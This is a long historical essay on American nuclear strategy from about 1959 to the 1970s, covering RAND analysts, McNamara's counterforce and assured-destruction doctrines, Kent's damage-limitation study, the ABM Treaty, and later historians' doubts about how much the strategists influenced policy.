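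Schelling's threshold gives a rough estimate of when a government should strike first. If it expects to lose 45 million people by striking first and 60 million if it is struck, it should attack only when it thinks the chance of an enemy attack is above 45/60, or 75 percent. That threshold is too reassuring, because the two figures assume different Soviet attackers. A Soviet force careful enough to kill 45 million Americans after an American first strike would kill far more than 60 million if it struck first. If it killed 120 million, the American threshold would drop to about 38 percent. Soviet leaders would also have to guess how tempted the Americans were to strike first, while knowing that Soviet weapons might not survive.

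Wohlstetter and Rowen's position required counterforce to be effective enough to save 100 million Americans, but not so effective that a president would be tempted to strike first. Nobody could be sure of keeping a force within that range, and a cautious Soviet planner would not count on the United States doing so.

The two men had helped persuade the Air Force that protecting its bombers mattered more than adding to them. They still thought so in 1959, and they asked for coded locks, command centers that could survive an attack, and better non-nuclear forces. But they also told the Air Force that the country needed "some expansion" of its nuclear effort, that the Air Force would keep the major role in general war, and that larger, more accurate missiles might suit counterforce better than Minuteman. They added that the economy could absorb another $10 billion or even $20 billion a year in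 defense spending. An officer could find arguments in the same memorandum for reducing both sides' fear of a surprise attack and for buying weapons that would increase the Soviet Union's fear of one.

### From a briefing to the war plan

Kaufmann briefed McNamara on counterforce in February 1961, a few weeks after McNamara took office. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Kaufmann had prepared for a four-hour meeting but finished within an hour because McNamara grasped the ideas quickly. McNamara then told his staff to redraft basic national security policy, including its assumptions about counterforce, and put this at the top of a list of 96 tasks. The account is secondhand, but McNamara's own papers from that year follow the same reasoning.

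The war plan that McNamara inherited, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), gave a president little choice. It replaced the separate nuclear plans of several commands. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) describes helping to create it in 1960 as an Air Force colonel. He won approval for it by arguing that the planners only had to make the best use of the weapons available, and that how much destruction was enough could be debated separately.

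In May 1961 McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff about adding options to the plan. Lemnitzer replied that the Chiefs agreed with the aims of controlling the response and avoiding unnecessary destruction (*Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*, 1961). A revised plan, SIOP-63, took effect in June 1962 and generally followed McNamara's priorities, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*.

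McNamara explained those priorities in the fall of 1961, in the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. He wanted forces that could absorb a Soviet attack and strike back at bomber bases and missile sites, while a protected reserve stayed ready to destroy Soviet cities. He rejected minimum deterrence for the reasons Wohlstetter and Rowen had given, and because it would weaken the protection of allies. He also rejected a "full first strike capability", a force that could leave the Soviet Union unable to do severe damage. The United States could not find Soviet missile submarines at sea or destroy enough missiles in hardened silos, and trying might provoke an arms race.

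McNamara presented the doctrine to NATO ministers in a secret speech at Athens in May 1962, and to the public at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor on June 16. In the Michigan speech, *The No-Cities Doctrine*, McNamara (1962) said that the main aim in a nuclear war should be the destruction of the enemy's forces, "not of his civilian population". He said the alliance gave the enemy "the strongest imaginable incentive" to spare American cities because it could hold back enough weapons to destroy the enemy's society.

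McNamara also wanted to discourage allies from building their own nuclear forces. A small allied force would probably have to aim at cities, and if an ally destroyed Moscow while the United States was trying to spare it, Soviet leaders would have no reason to hold back. He called such forces dangerous and insisted on central control. His doctrine thus served an American interest in keeping nuclear decisions in Washington, as well as the purpose Kaufmann had given it.

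It was unclear whether a war could follow these rules. Staff officers compiled the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966) from McNamara's statements. They knew of no Soviet response to his offer, and they could not see how the Soviet Union could attack American bases without badly damaging cities, or how Americans would recognize a Soviet attempt to spare the cities. Kent later had to account for the fallout that a northwest wind would carry to Chicago from attacks on missile silos in the Dakotas.

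Another difficulty was that the doctrine depended on Soviet leaders holding weapons in reserve while American missiles were destroying those weapons. Restraint would be easier if their reserves were safe, but counterforce was an attempt to threaten those reserves.

### How the Air Force used the doctrine

If the purpose of American missiles was to destroy Soviet ones, the United States would need more of them whenever the Soviet Union built more. For 1967 the Air Force wanted 2,300 Minuteman missiles in fixed silos, while McNamara recommended 900. The forces the Air Force and Navy requested would have cost about $10 billion more over five years than the forces he recommended. McNamara told Kennedy that the extra weapons would add very little. The table gives his estimates of the share of targets each force would destroy in 1967, after a Soviet first strike and under middling assumptions.

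| Soviet target | McNamara's force | Services' force |
|---|---|---|
| Urban industry | 79% | 79% |
| Bomber bases | 94% | 99% |
| Supporting airfields | 72% | 96% |
| Nuclear storage and production | 46% | 79% |
| Unprotected intercontinental missile sites | 82% | 97% |
| Hardened intercontinental missile sites | 7% | 25% |

The larger force would do no more damage to Soviet industry, so a secretary who cared only about retaliating against cities could easily have dismissed it. But it would do noticeably better against several of the military targets that McNamara had just told Kennedy were worth attacking. McNamara's stronger argument against the larger force was that three-quarters of the hardened missile sites would still survive, as the last row shows.

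In November 1962 the Joint Chiefs pressed the argument further, in a memorandum that the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces. They agreed that a full first-strike capability was not feasible, but called a lesser one "both feasible and desirable". By this they meant the ability to attack first, greatly reduce the damage the enemy could do, and come out ahead. They thought the United States needed it to convince the allies that it would use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces overran Europe. They wanted more Minuteman missiles than McNamara had approved, and objected to the possible cancellation of Skybolt, a bomber-launched missile, saying that 100 more Minutemen could not replace 1,012 Skybolts.

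This followed from RAND's argument about allies. If a president's threat to use nuclear weapons first is believable only when he can limit the damage at home, he needs forces that work well in a first strike. McNamara wanted to reassure allies without having a first-strike force, and the Chiefs were right that this was hard to do.

The Air Force also linked the doctrine to a bomber it had wanted for years, the fast, high-flying B-70. It renamed the plane the RS-70, for "reconnaissance-strike", and proposed using it to find and attack targets that missiles had missed. McNamara (1962) told a congressional committee in March that the B-70 had never had the full support of the president, his science advisers or the Joint Chiefs.

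### Assured destruction as a limit on spending

McNamara was already losing confidence in counterforce when he spoke at Ann Arbor. The State Department reports that shortly before the speech, he scribbled on a memorandum that a country's relative military position after a nuclear war meant little to him "when each side has the capacity to destroy the other's civilization". In November 1962 he ranked counterforce below the ability to destroy Soviet society, and in 1963 he began emphasizing assured destruction. Others were losing confidence too. In February 1963 Bundy said that planners who thought the United States would win by killing 100 million Russians while losing 30 million Americans were living in "a total dreamland".

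McNamara put numbers on the new standard in December 1964, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He thought it reasonable to assume that the Soviet Union would cease to exist as a national society if it lost about a quarter of its people, or 55 million, and more than two-thirds of its industry. The table shows how much damage he expected from different numbers of one-megaton warheads if Soviet citizens had few fallout shelters.

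| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million | 50% |
| 200 | 46 million | 65% |
| 400 | 68 million | 74% |
| 800 | 94 million | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 million | 79% |
| 1,600 | 118 million | 80% |

Between 200 and 400 warheads would meet the standard. Increasing the attack from 400 warheads to 1,600 would destroy only another 6 percent of Soviet industry, and each additional warhead would kill fewer people than the one before. The standard was close to the point where more weapons would add little. McNamara admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter the Soviet leadership.

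The number helped him refuse requests for more offensive weapons. Once American forces could meet the standard after the worst Soviet attack, anyone who wanted more had to show that the additional weapons would limit damage to the United States at a reasonable price. Counterforce had provided no such stopping point, because the list of targets grew with the Soviet force.

The United States used assured destruction, a standard based on cities and industry, more to judge how many weapons it needed than to choose targets. In 1963 McNamara told the president that his calculations did not reflect "our actual targeting doctrine in the event deterrence fails". The guidance for the next war plan, SIOP-64, closely resembled the guidance for SIOP-63, so the plan still included many Soviet military targets.

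The staff of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in 1966 that McNamara had "outwardly fallen back" from the no-cities strategy. They also noted that the budget for strategic offensive forces had fallen from $7.6 billion in fiscal year 1962 to $5.1 billion in 1967, while total defense spending rose. The decline is consistent with a standard that limited purchases, though by then the United States had already paid for much of its missile force. The staff thought the war in Vietnam might also explain some of the decline.

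### Kent's calculation

McNamara still had to decide how much to spend on limiting damage. Pentagon officers, not RAND analysts, produced the study that did most to settle this, though RAND published Kent's account of it decades later. In early 1964 Enthoven's office started a review of nuclear forces, divided into 18 separate topics. Kent, by then a brigadier general on the staff of Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, thought the review had almost no chance of producing anything useful. He proposed studying every means of limiting damage together, and Brown told him to do it himself.

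Kent's team first divided a map of American population and industry into circles with a radius of about five miles, roughly the area a one-megaton bomb would devastate. They ranked the circles by value and assumed the Soviet Union would aim each missile where it would destroy the most. They let the Soviet attack change in response to American defenses, since a fixed attack would make the defenses look better than they were.

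They then considered five ways to reduce the damage: fallout shelters, missile defense, bomber defense, attacks on missiles and bombers at their bases, and attacks on submarines at sea. For each, they plotted survivors against spending, and every curve flattened as spending rose. If the last million dollars spent on shelters saved more people than the last million spent on interceptors, the team moved money from interceptors to shelters. They kept adjusting until the last million saved the same number of people whichever way they spent it.

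In one case, Kent's team found that the United States would have to spend $28 billion to keep 70 percent of its people alive against a Soviet attacking force that had cost $37 billion. The best division of the U.S. money was $12.8 billion for missile defense, about $6 billion for attacks on Soviet bases and silos, $5.2 billion for civil defense, about $3 billion for bomber defense and about $1 billion for hunting submarines.

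The published study put the ratio of American to Soviet costs at 0.8 to 1 for 70 percent survival and 1.7 to 1 for 90 percent. At the lower level, defense seemed to cost less than offense. But Kent recalls that the team had used the official ruble-dollar exchange rate, which made Soviet missiles look too expensive. When the team assumed that a missile cost the Soviet Union about as much as it cost the United States, the ratios rose to roughly 2 to 1 and 6 to 1, and McNamara saw these revised figures.

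At a ratio of 2 to 1, if the Soviet Union spends another $5 billion on missiles, the United States must spend another $10 billion to keep 70 percent of its people alive in an attack. Keeping 90 percent alive, at 6 to 1, takes another $30 billion. The Soviet Union can keep adding missiles for as long as it can afford to, and each time the United States must spend more than the Soviet Union did. Even if the United States pays for the 70 percent level, about 63 million of its 210 million people die.

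The attacker's main advantage was that it could choose its targets after the defender had placed its defenses. *Damage Limiting* (1964), a study prepared for Brown's position that January, priced a reliable Soviet missile at $25 million and an American interceptor at $1.25 million. If the missile released a warhead and ten decoys, one interceptor for each of the 11 objects would cost about $14 million, less than the missile. But interceptors near Chicago could not protect Boston. To protect 20 cities against that one missile, the United States would need 11 interceptors near each, or 220 in all, costing $275 million.

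The study used a more careful method, which assumed that the United States would defend only its most valuable areas and accept some losses. It estimated that offsetting one more Soviet missile would cost $140 million if 60 percent of American industry was to survive, and $500 million, or 20 times the price of the missile, if 80 percent was to survive.

Destroying Soviet missiles before launch looked much cheaper. A reliable Minuteman cost $12 million and had a 60 percent chance of destroying the site it was aimed at. If the site held three Soviet missiles, as some did, the first Minuteman would destroy 1.8 of them on average, for less than $7 million each. When the study added such attacks to the defenses, the United States had to spend only 50 to 90 cents to offset each extra dollar the Soviets spent, across cases in which 40 to 70 percent of U.S. industry survived.

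This low cost depended on Soviet mistakes. If the Soviet Union put each missile at a separate site, the United States would have to spend $1 to $3 for each Soviet dollar. The Soviet Union could also put missiles on submarines, or fire them before the Minutemen arrived. By 1966 it was building silos that held one missile each, according to the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. The study had identified this as the sensible response.

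Kent still found a limited use for counterforce. Enthoven's plans assigned no Minutemen to Soviet silos, reasoning that the United States would not strike first and the silos would be mostly empty. Kent calculated that one missile per silo was worth buying even if only 20 percent of the silos still held a missile, and Enthoven accepted this. The Air Force's representative, a two-star general, wanted two per silo and claimed that each missile had a 90 percent chance of success. Kent pointed out that such a high success rate undermined the case for a second missile. It would raise the chance of destroying the silo by only 9 percentage points (0.1 × 0.9), compared with 24 points at Kent's figure of 60 percent.

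The general complained that Kent was "selling the Air Force down the river". By Kent's account, General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, opened a meeting about the complaint by saying he intended to demote Kent, but dropped the matter after hearing the arithmetic. Kent is the only source for this story and comes out of it well, but it suggests that the general who complained had decided how many missiles he wanted before working out why he needed them.

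Kent remembers McNamara responding to the study by saying that the United States would probably not win this race and should avoid it. Critics would always point out that 70 percent survival meant more than 60 million dead. McNamara instead wanted a treaty limiting nationwide defenses, an idea that eventually led to the ABM Treaty.

In December 1964 McNamara still listed damage limitation as the second objective, after assured destruction, although Kent recalls that it disappeared from the objectives in McNamara's memorandum that year. In 1966 McNamara was still comparing plans for city defenses. He kept the aim but would not pay for a serious attempt to achieve it. The Department of Defense memorandum contains Kent's central finding, that the Soviet Union could defeat an American effort to save more than 80 percent of the population while spending much less than the United States. The study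 probably strengthened a decision McNamara was already making, since he had moved away from counterforce before Kent began.

### Limited options and long competition

Counterforce capability kept growing after McNamara stopped promoting the doctrine. In his 1966 memorandum, McNamara rejected a major damage-limitation program but approved multiple warheads for some Minuteman missiles and for Poseidon, a new submarine missile, so that enough warheads would get through if the Soviet Union built missile defenses. He described the planned American forces as "very accurate" and observed that Soviet leaders seemed to see them as a potential first-strike threat. The worst case he thought worth preparing for was a similar Soviet force, with up to 150 large missiles carrying six accurate warheads each, and extensive missile defenses.

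James Schlesinger revived the idea of a controlled nuclear war. He was an economist who had directed strategic studies at RAND before entering the government in 1969, and became secretary of defense in 1973. In January 1974 he announced that the United States would add smaller attacks to its war plan, and Nixon approved the policy the same month. By then each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Schlesinger argued that a president facing a limited Soviet attack should have options other than doing nothing or launching an enormous strike. The president might, for example, destroy a few airfields to show that he was willing to go further, while leaving Soviet leaders with a great deal to lose.

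Kaufmann had also wanted to bargain by holding weapons back, but he had combined this with a broad attack on Soviet forces. Schlesinger's options could be much smaller and did not depend on disarming the Soviet Union. Critics worried that a president with a plan that seemed modest would be more likely to use nuclear weapons, and that neither side could be confident of stopping once the fighting had turned nuclear. They also objected to Schlesinger's request for more accurate and powerful Minuteman warheads, which in large numbers could threaten Soviet silos.

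Marshall brought a different RAND idea to the Pentagon. He had joined RAND in 1949, and in October 1973 he became director of the new Office of Net Assessment, which compared American forces with those of rivals (Schutte 2012, *Casting Net Assessment*). In a 1972 RAND report, Marshall had urged officials to treat the arms rivalry as a decades-long contest. He wanted them to study how Soviet institutions actually made decisions, find areas where the United States had a lasting strength, and compete there, so that the Soviet Union had to spend heavily to keep up.

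Others had already reasoned this way. Wohlstetter and Rowen had wanted measures that would force the enemy into "infeasibly expensive countermeasures". McNamara thought the Soviet Union's greatest military mistake was its spending on air defense, and he valued American bombers partly because they encouraged it. Marshall turned this reasoning into a method, which was plainly meant to gain an advantage. Schelling had hoped that the two governments would agree to stop wasting money on programs that canceled each other out, while Marshall wanted the Soviet Union to waste more than the United States did. The effects were not always dangerous, since money the Soviet Union spent on air defense could not be spent on missiles aimed at American silos.

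American missiles kept getting more accurate. The Air Force improved Minuteman in the late 1970s and began to deploy the MX, with ten warheads, in 1986. In 1990 the Navy introduced Trident II, the first American submarine missile accurate enough to seriously threaten hardened silos. The Soviet Union was improving its own missiles at the same time, and American officials used this to justify the American programs. Schlesinger's doctrine gave the programs another purpose, but work on accuracy and multiple warheads had begun years earlier under McNamara, who had publicly turned to assured destruction.

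### What the services would have bought anyway

In 1961 the services were planning against the same Soviet Union, but the Air Force and the Navy each asked mostly for the weapons it would operate. For the 1963 budget the Air Force wanted 600 Minuteman missiles in fixed silos and no Polaris missiles. The Navy wanted 160 Polaris missiles, 100 Minutemen and no Skybolts. The Army, which would operate none of these weapons, asked for 100 Minutemen and 96 Polaris missiles, the same numbers that McNamara recommended. Counterforce gave the Air Force a better argument for Minuteman, but the Air Force would very likely have asked for more than 100 even without it.

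The size of the Minuteman force also followed doctrine only loosely. The Eisenhower administration had planned 540 missiles by mid-1964. In 1961 McNamara planned 1,000 by 1967, including 100 mobile missiles, and used counterforce to justify the number. In August 1963 his department proposed 1,200 by 1969 and used assured destruction to justify that number. By 1966 the plan was 1,000 again. Carl Kaysen, Bundy's deputy, criticized the 1963 proposal in comments that the State Department later published. He expected Enthoven to respond by changing the rationale "without changing the figures".

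Politics explains the number at least as well. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* describes a 1961 dispute over McNamara's program, which the services thought too small and several of Kennedy's staff thought too big. Two years later, according to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22*, McNamara wanted to add 50 Minutemen in the next budget, while Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, wanted 200. McNamara repeatedly chose a figure between what the services requested and what the White House staff preferred, and the analysts' calculations helped him defend it against both.

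RAND's influence is easier to see in the parts of the program that added few weapons. Wohlstetter and Rowen had asked for much more spending on communications and command posts that could survive an attack, and for plans that gave a president some choice. McNamara pursued both. The Joint Chiefs accepted the goal of greater control, but their own requests focused on numbers of missiles and aircraft.

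Civil defense is the clearest case of an idea that lacked military backing, because no service stood to gain much from shelters. Kahn, Wohlstetter and Rowen all wanted them as part of damage limitation. *Damage Limiting* estimated that a full program of fallout shelters would cost $5.8 billion and raise the share of Americans who survived an attack by 400 missiles from 30 to 52 percent. That would save about 46 million more people, at roughly $125 each, and the study found no better use for the first $5.8 billion. The Kennedy administration asked for substantial spending on civil defense, but Congress never approved it, while the Air Force got its 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

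## How the ideas reached government, and whose purposes they served

Congress had not agreed to pay for fallout shelters, despite good figures supporting them. To get a proposal adopted, RAND's analysts also needed someone with power who already wanted the result or could be persuaded to want it. They had several ways of reaching such people.

### Routes into government

RAND's ideas first reached government through its sponsor, the Air Force. Few generals would read a long technical report, so analysts turned their findings into a talk with charts and maps and gave it to one audience after another. Szalai describes how the basing study went to a committee of Air Force specialists and then to the Air Force Council, a board of senior generals. The officers who heard these briefings could move the bombers, but they also decided which parts of the advice to accept. Because the study was secret,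 hardly anyone outside the Air Force could press them about the rest. The Air Force could bring bombers home and leave the concrete shelters unbuilt without explaining why in public.

When McNamara took over the Pentagon in 1961, several analysts who had been advisers became officials. Hitch became comptroller, in charge of the budget. Enthoven worked under him and later ran a separate office of systems analysis. Rowen joined International Security Affairs, the office that dealt with allies and arms control. Hitch's budget system grouped weapons by purpose instead of by service, so the Air Force's Minuteman and the Navy's Polaris appeared in the same program, and McNamara could ask which did the job for less money. Enthoven could draft the memorandum in which McNamara refused missiles the Air Force wanted, whereas an outside adviser could only suggest that it buy fewer. But Enthoven worked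 for McNamara, and Kaysen expected him to answer criticism of a missile program by changing its rationale and keeping its numbers.

Officials also applied ideas that had nothing to do with preventing nuclear war. John McNaughton, a friend and protégé of Schelling, later headed the office where Rowen had worked. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Gavin (2026) describes how the Johnson administration used McNaughton's plans to bomb North Vietnam in measured steps. The administration wanted to change the behavior of North Vietnam's leaders, as Schelling thought limited violence could, rather than defeat its armies. Gavin calls the bombing one of the worst and most tragic military operations in American history.

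Other analysts stayed outside and worked as consultants. Kaufmann came to the Pentagon from RAND in 1961 and served seven secretaries of defense, writing speeches, reports and memoranda for them. In *Realistically imagining the unimaginable*, Li (2018) argues that this self-described "ghost-writer" had considerable influence because he had so much freedom in drafting. The secretaries still had to be willing to sign what he wrote. Li also finds that Kaufmann never really believed in the nuclear wars he helped to plan for, and would rather have spent the money on conventional forces. He said so more boldly after he left for the Brookings Institution, a research center in Washington.

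Schelling's paper on the Berlin crisis reached a reader even more powerful than Kaufmann's. President Kennedy took it to his family's vacation home for the weekend of July 21, 1961, and Bundy noted that it had made a "deep impression" on him. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw the flaw in using a few nuclear weapons as a warning. If the United States used three, the Soviet Union might use six and the United States twelve, until one side decided that a full first strike made more sense. Kennedy never had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons this way. No effect of the paper can now be identified, and Gavin argues that it contributed nothing to the political bargain over Germany that ended the crisis.

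Presidents also heard from appointed panels. In 1957 a panel of Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee began to study fallout shelters under H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who had helped found RAND and chaired its board. The panel soon took up the safety of the bombers as well. In *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, delivered on November 7, a month after Sputnik, it asked for better-protected bombers, many more missiles and a national shelter program, at a cost of roughly $44 billion over five years. Eisenhower declined most of it. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) quotes his reaction to the idea of nuclear war: "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

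The panel can take little credit for SAC's new bomber alert. Wilson cites a newspaper report of the alert from November 9, two days after the panel's report, and no air force could have arranged it that quickly. The panel had more effect on Wiesner, a member who directed its staff. Its report asked for a military buildup, but working on it convinced him that no defense could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match American efforts. This led him to work on disarmament, and he became one of the leading advocates of limiting weapons.

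The last route was open publication. The publisher of the *Daedalus* issue on arms control rushed out an enlarged edition in early 1961, sold all 20,000 copies and printed more, which Adler calls unprecedented for such a specialized work. Schelling and Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* went to members of the Kennedy administration within weeks of the inauguration. Many of these readers had just come from RAND or from universities in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Schelling and Halperin had tried out the book's argument. The book probably did more to give colleagues who had moved to Washington a common vocabulary than to persuade people new to its ideas.

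### Four premises

Analysts had many routes into government, but that alone does not show that they brought restraint into nuclear policy. That claim depends on four conditions. The analysts must have formed or sharpened the idea, and they must have had access to people who could act on it. Those people must have acted because of the argument, and their action must have changed weapons, plans or behavior. The table shows how well three ideas meet these conditions.

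| Idea | Analysts formed or sharpened it | They had access | Officials acted because of it | It changed forces or conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting bomber bases | Sharpened it | Yes | In part | Yes, except for the shelters |
| Locks on weapons | Sharpened it | Some | Not shown | Yes |
| Sparing cities | Sharpened it | Yes | Yes, for about two years | War plans, yes; purchases, doubtful |

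RAND didn't invent any of the three from scratch. The Air Force was already working on the first two, and even the no-cities doctrine had been anticipated by William Borden, a Yale law student. In a 1946 book, he predicted that nuclear powers would spare each other's cities and attack military installations. Kaufmann turned this prediction into a policy, with a protected reserve and a bargain to offer the enemy. Making a vague idea usable is real intellectual work, and it is what officials most need when they have a decision to make.

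The analysts' access to officials is the easiest premise to establish, but it proves little about their influence. Kennedy read Schelling's Berlin paper closely and then did something other than what it recommended. It is doubtful whether Iklé's argument for locks on nuclear weapons ever reached the people around Kennedy.

Officials would probably have moved many of the bombers and ordered some kind of lock even without RAND's arguments. RAND's figures more likely affected how soon the Air Force moved the bombers and what it did with the overseas bases.

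The no-cities doctrine is the best evidence that RAND's ideas changed policy, because McNamara began rewriting policy along Kaufmann's lines soon after the briefing. But the doctrine also suited his aims toward the allies, and he dropped it too quickly to have been deeply convinced by it. Once he learned how much money the services would request to carry it out, he looked for another doctrine.

All three ideas had some lasting effect, but none required the United States to give up a capability. Protected bases and locks made the existing force safer, and the idea of sparing cities gave the Air Force a reason to ask for more missiles. Even if every premise held in every case, the analysts would have brought only ideas about stability and better targeting into policy. The clearest example of restraint is the ABM Treaty of 1972, and the political scientist Emanuel Adler based the best-known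 argument for the experts' influence on it.

### Adler's case for the experts

Adler treats the American arms controllers as an epistemic community, a network of experts recognized as authorities on a subject that matters for policy. Its members share basic values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. The *Introduction* to the journal issue containing his article explains that when a problem is technical and the outcome uncertain, officials depend on such specialists, who can shape what a government thinks its interests are. Nuclear war was an extreme case because two nuclear-armed sides had never fought one, so leaders had to base their expectations on theories.

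Adler argues that American experts worked out the theory of arms control and that the US government chose it over rival theories as the basis for negotiation. In his account, the experts then passed the theory on to Soviet counterparts, and the two governments wrote it into the ABM Treaty. He describes the experts as belonging to several factions, which held together because they had common opponents.

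Adler also credits the experts with a good deal of practical work. He says they supplied a coherent agenda for the talks, helped to think through American bargaining positions, drafted rules, studied ways of verifying them, and proposed reviews of the treaty and conditions for leaving it. This is the most convincing part of his case, because someone had to know what a radar could do before diplomats could limit it, and few politicians did.

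Schelling described a similar change to Congress in 1969. He said the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had first become the main test for choosing a weapon and was now the main test for designing an agreement with the Soviet Union. He was describing the success of his own ideas, so his testimony is better evidence of what arms controllers believed than of what persuaded governments.

The people who had to be persuaded were often unimpressed. Adler himself cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that most senior officers thought these theories "odd". The theories seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps not aim at Soviet forces, or even defend its own cities. Gavin reports that Soviet officials found the argument against defenses bizarre. He also reports that Nixon wanted nuclear superiority, saw advantages in seeming reckless in a crisis, and did not accept the main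 premises of stability. Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said that crises had historically been caused by political conditions, "not by the arms race as such."

If Nixon did not believe the theory, he must have signed for some other reason. Peace Magazine's obituary *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* credits public opposition to nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs. But experts had helped organize that opposition. Wilson (2014), in *Insiders and outsiders*, describes arms controllers joining rallies of residents near the planned missile sites and criticizing the system before Congress while also using their connections in the White House. Kahn, who favored missile defense, complained that about 90 percent of the scientists who spoke publicly about it were opposed.

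The experts therefore influenced Nixon, but by a different path from the one Adler emphasizes. They made it harder to win support for missile defense from voters and senators, and Nixon then traded away a system he might not have been able to build. A government can adopt the policy experts recommend without accepting their beliefs, which may also explain why American leaders kept buying accurate missiles with several warheads after 1972. People who had accepted the theory would have been reluctant to buy them.

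### Arguments in search of a decision

The journalist Fred Kaplan wrote in 1983 that RAND's strategists had taught a generation of leaders to think about the bomb as they did. Several historians have since doubted this. Bruce Kuklick argued in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that the strategists' ideas were poor guides to action and mostly served to justify what politicians had decided for other reasons. Schelling liked to compare superpower bargaining to drivers jockeying in traffic or parents managing children. Kuklick, whom Gavin quotes, objected that the stakes in traffic are much lower, since a driver who fails ends up with "a smashed fender".

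Trachtenberg identified a different weakness. He found that the same strategists were drawn, often at the same time, to the view that nuclear weapons had made all-out war absurd and to the view that a government could use the threat of such a war for political purposes. An official who wanted a treaty could cite Schelling on mutual safety, and one who wanted to frighten Moscow could cite him on the uses of risk. Because the theory supported both courses, officials had to find their reason for choosing one of them elsewhere.

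Szalai tries to explain why officials took up some of the ideas and not others. His answer, which he calls "contextual suasion," is that an argument persuades when it fits what the audience already believes about its traditions and interests. The audience may then come to believe the argument or may simply use it. On his account, the strategists' ideas lasted because people could use them to make many different policies sound scientific. How accurately the ideas described nuclear war mattered less, since nobody could check.

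This explanation risks being circular, because one can always say afterward that a successful idea must have fitted. RAND's early history offers a fairer test. Paxson's team and Wohlstetter's worked for the same sponsor, and both supported their advice with elaborate cost comparisons. Paxson asked pilots who wanted jets to accept cheap propeller aircraft, while Wohlstetter offered them a way to keep their jets and lose fewer of them. The pilots' known preferences made the difference in reception predictable, which favors Szalai. But Paxson's analysis was also much worse, so it is hard to tell whether fit or quality explains the difference.

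The sceptics are most convincing on numbers of weapons. McNamara's department defended roughly the same Minuteman force first by counterforce and then by assured destruction, so neither doctrine can have determined its size. The sceptics are less convincing when they assume that an idea used to justify a policy can't also influence it. A reason that an official adopts for convenience can still limit what he and his opponents can ask for later, as assured destruction did.

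### "Strange Stability"

Wilson (2025) takes the sceptical case furthest, arguing in *Strange Stability* that the scientists credited with restraining the arms race ended up protecting the institutions that ran it. He covers RAND, but writes mainly about science advisers in general, many of them physicists at universities and companies.

In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, he says that American strategists already wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons when they began to talk about strategic stability. They later applied stability theory flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, often to defend policies they preferred for other reasons.

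"Deterrence" and "stability" could serve very different purposes. In an extract from the book, Wilson traces the noun "deterrence" to nineteenth-century criminology. Senator Brien McMahon, a lawyer who had lectured on deterring criminals, brought it into the nuclear debate in September 1951 while asking for thousands of atomic bombs. According to Wilson, the physicist C. W. Sherwin defined a "truly stable state" in 1956 as one in which his own side's forces and cities were safe and the enemy's were exposed. Soviet officials later learned to use the word "stability" too. Gavin cites the historian Susan Colbourn's point that their SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe, met standards of mobility and reduced vulnerability that American negotiators had proposed.

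The policy came before the theory of stability, so the theory did not produce it. This order of events doesn't show that the theory was false or its proponents insincere. People can discover a good reason for something they already do, as they did when they boiled water before they knew about germs.

Wilson also says the advisers represented the powerful institutions that employed them, including very successful weapons contractors, and that those institutions' interests shaped the advisers' arguments. In his account, the advisers always wanted more research and development, and he calls them "R&D elites". In a sympathetic review, *Strange Stability*, the technology policy scholar Matias (2026) highlights Wilson's name for their position, the "doctrine of development without deployment". A scientist who held it could oppose building a missile defense and still favor paying laboratories to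 design one.

Wilson argues that the same interests led them to rule out disarmament. They said that nobody could verify it or erase the knowledge of how to build bombs, and, like Schelling, they warned of a race to rearm. He observes that this position was very convenient for the organizations they worked with. *Containing science*, a dissertation on scientists who challenged nuclear weapons, adds that the government promoted such technical objections to weaken the case for disarmament, so officials helped decide which scientists the public heard.

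An argument can be both convenient and correct, though, and the danger of such a race is real. Not all the advisers dismissed disarmament either, as Wiesner's plan for staged reductions shows. In an earlier talk, summarized in Stanford FSI's *Disarmament, Arms Control, and Stability*, Wilson himself contrasted the fixed balance that strategists preferred with Wiesner's proposal. Wiesner, a control engineer, wanted a comprehensive system of controls that would continually correct the arms race, much as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature.

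Reviewers outside the field have mostly welcomed the book. Publishers Weekly's review of *Strange Stability* calls it eye-opening and stresses the scientists' financial incentive to escalate the arms race. Matias reports that Commander Michael Axel, in his review for the US Naval Institute, argued that policymakers feel pressed to rely on experts' forecasts because governments so rarely use nuclear weapons that there is little experience to go on. Adler and Wilson describe much the same dependence but disagree about what the experts did with it.

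The angriest replies concern two physicists, Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who published a famous article against missile defense in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Wilson retold their story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on January 5, 2026. According to Matias's summary of Wilson's account, their first draft supported the system, the magazine's editors steered them into opposing it, and both men were earning money from weapons makers at the time. The *Bulletin*'s *Hans Bethe* lists four replies, including ones by Garwin's son Tom and by Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had worked with both men.

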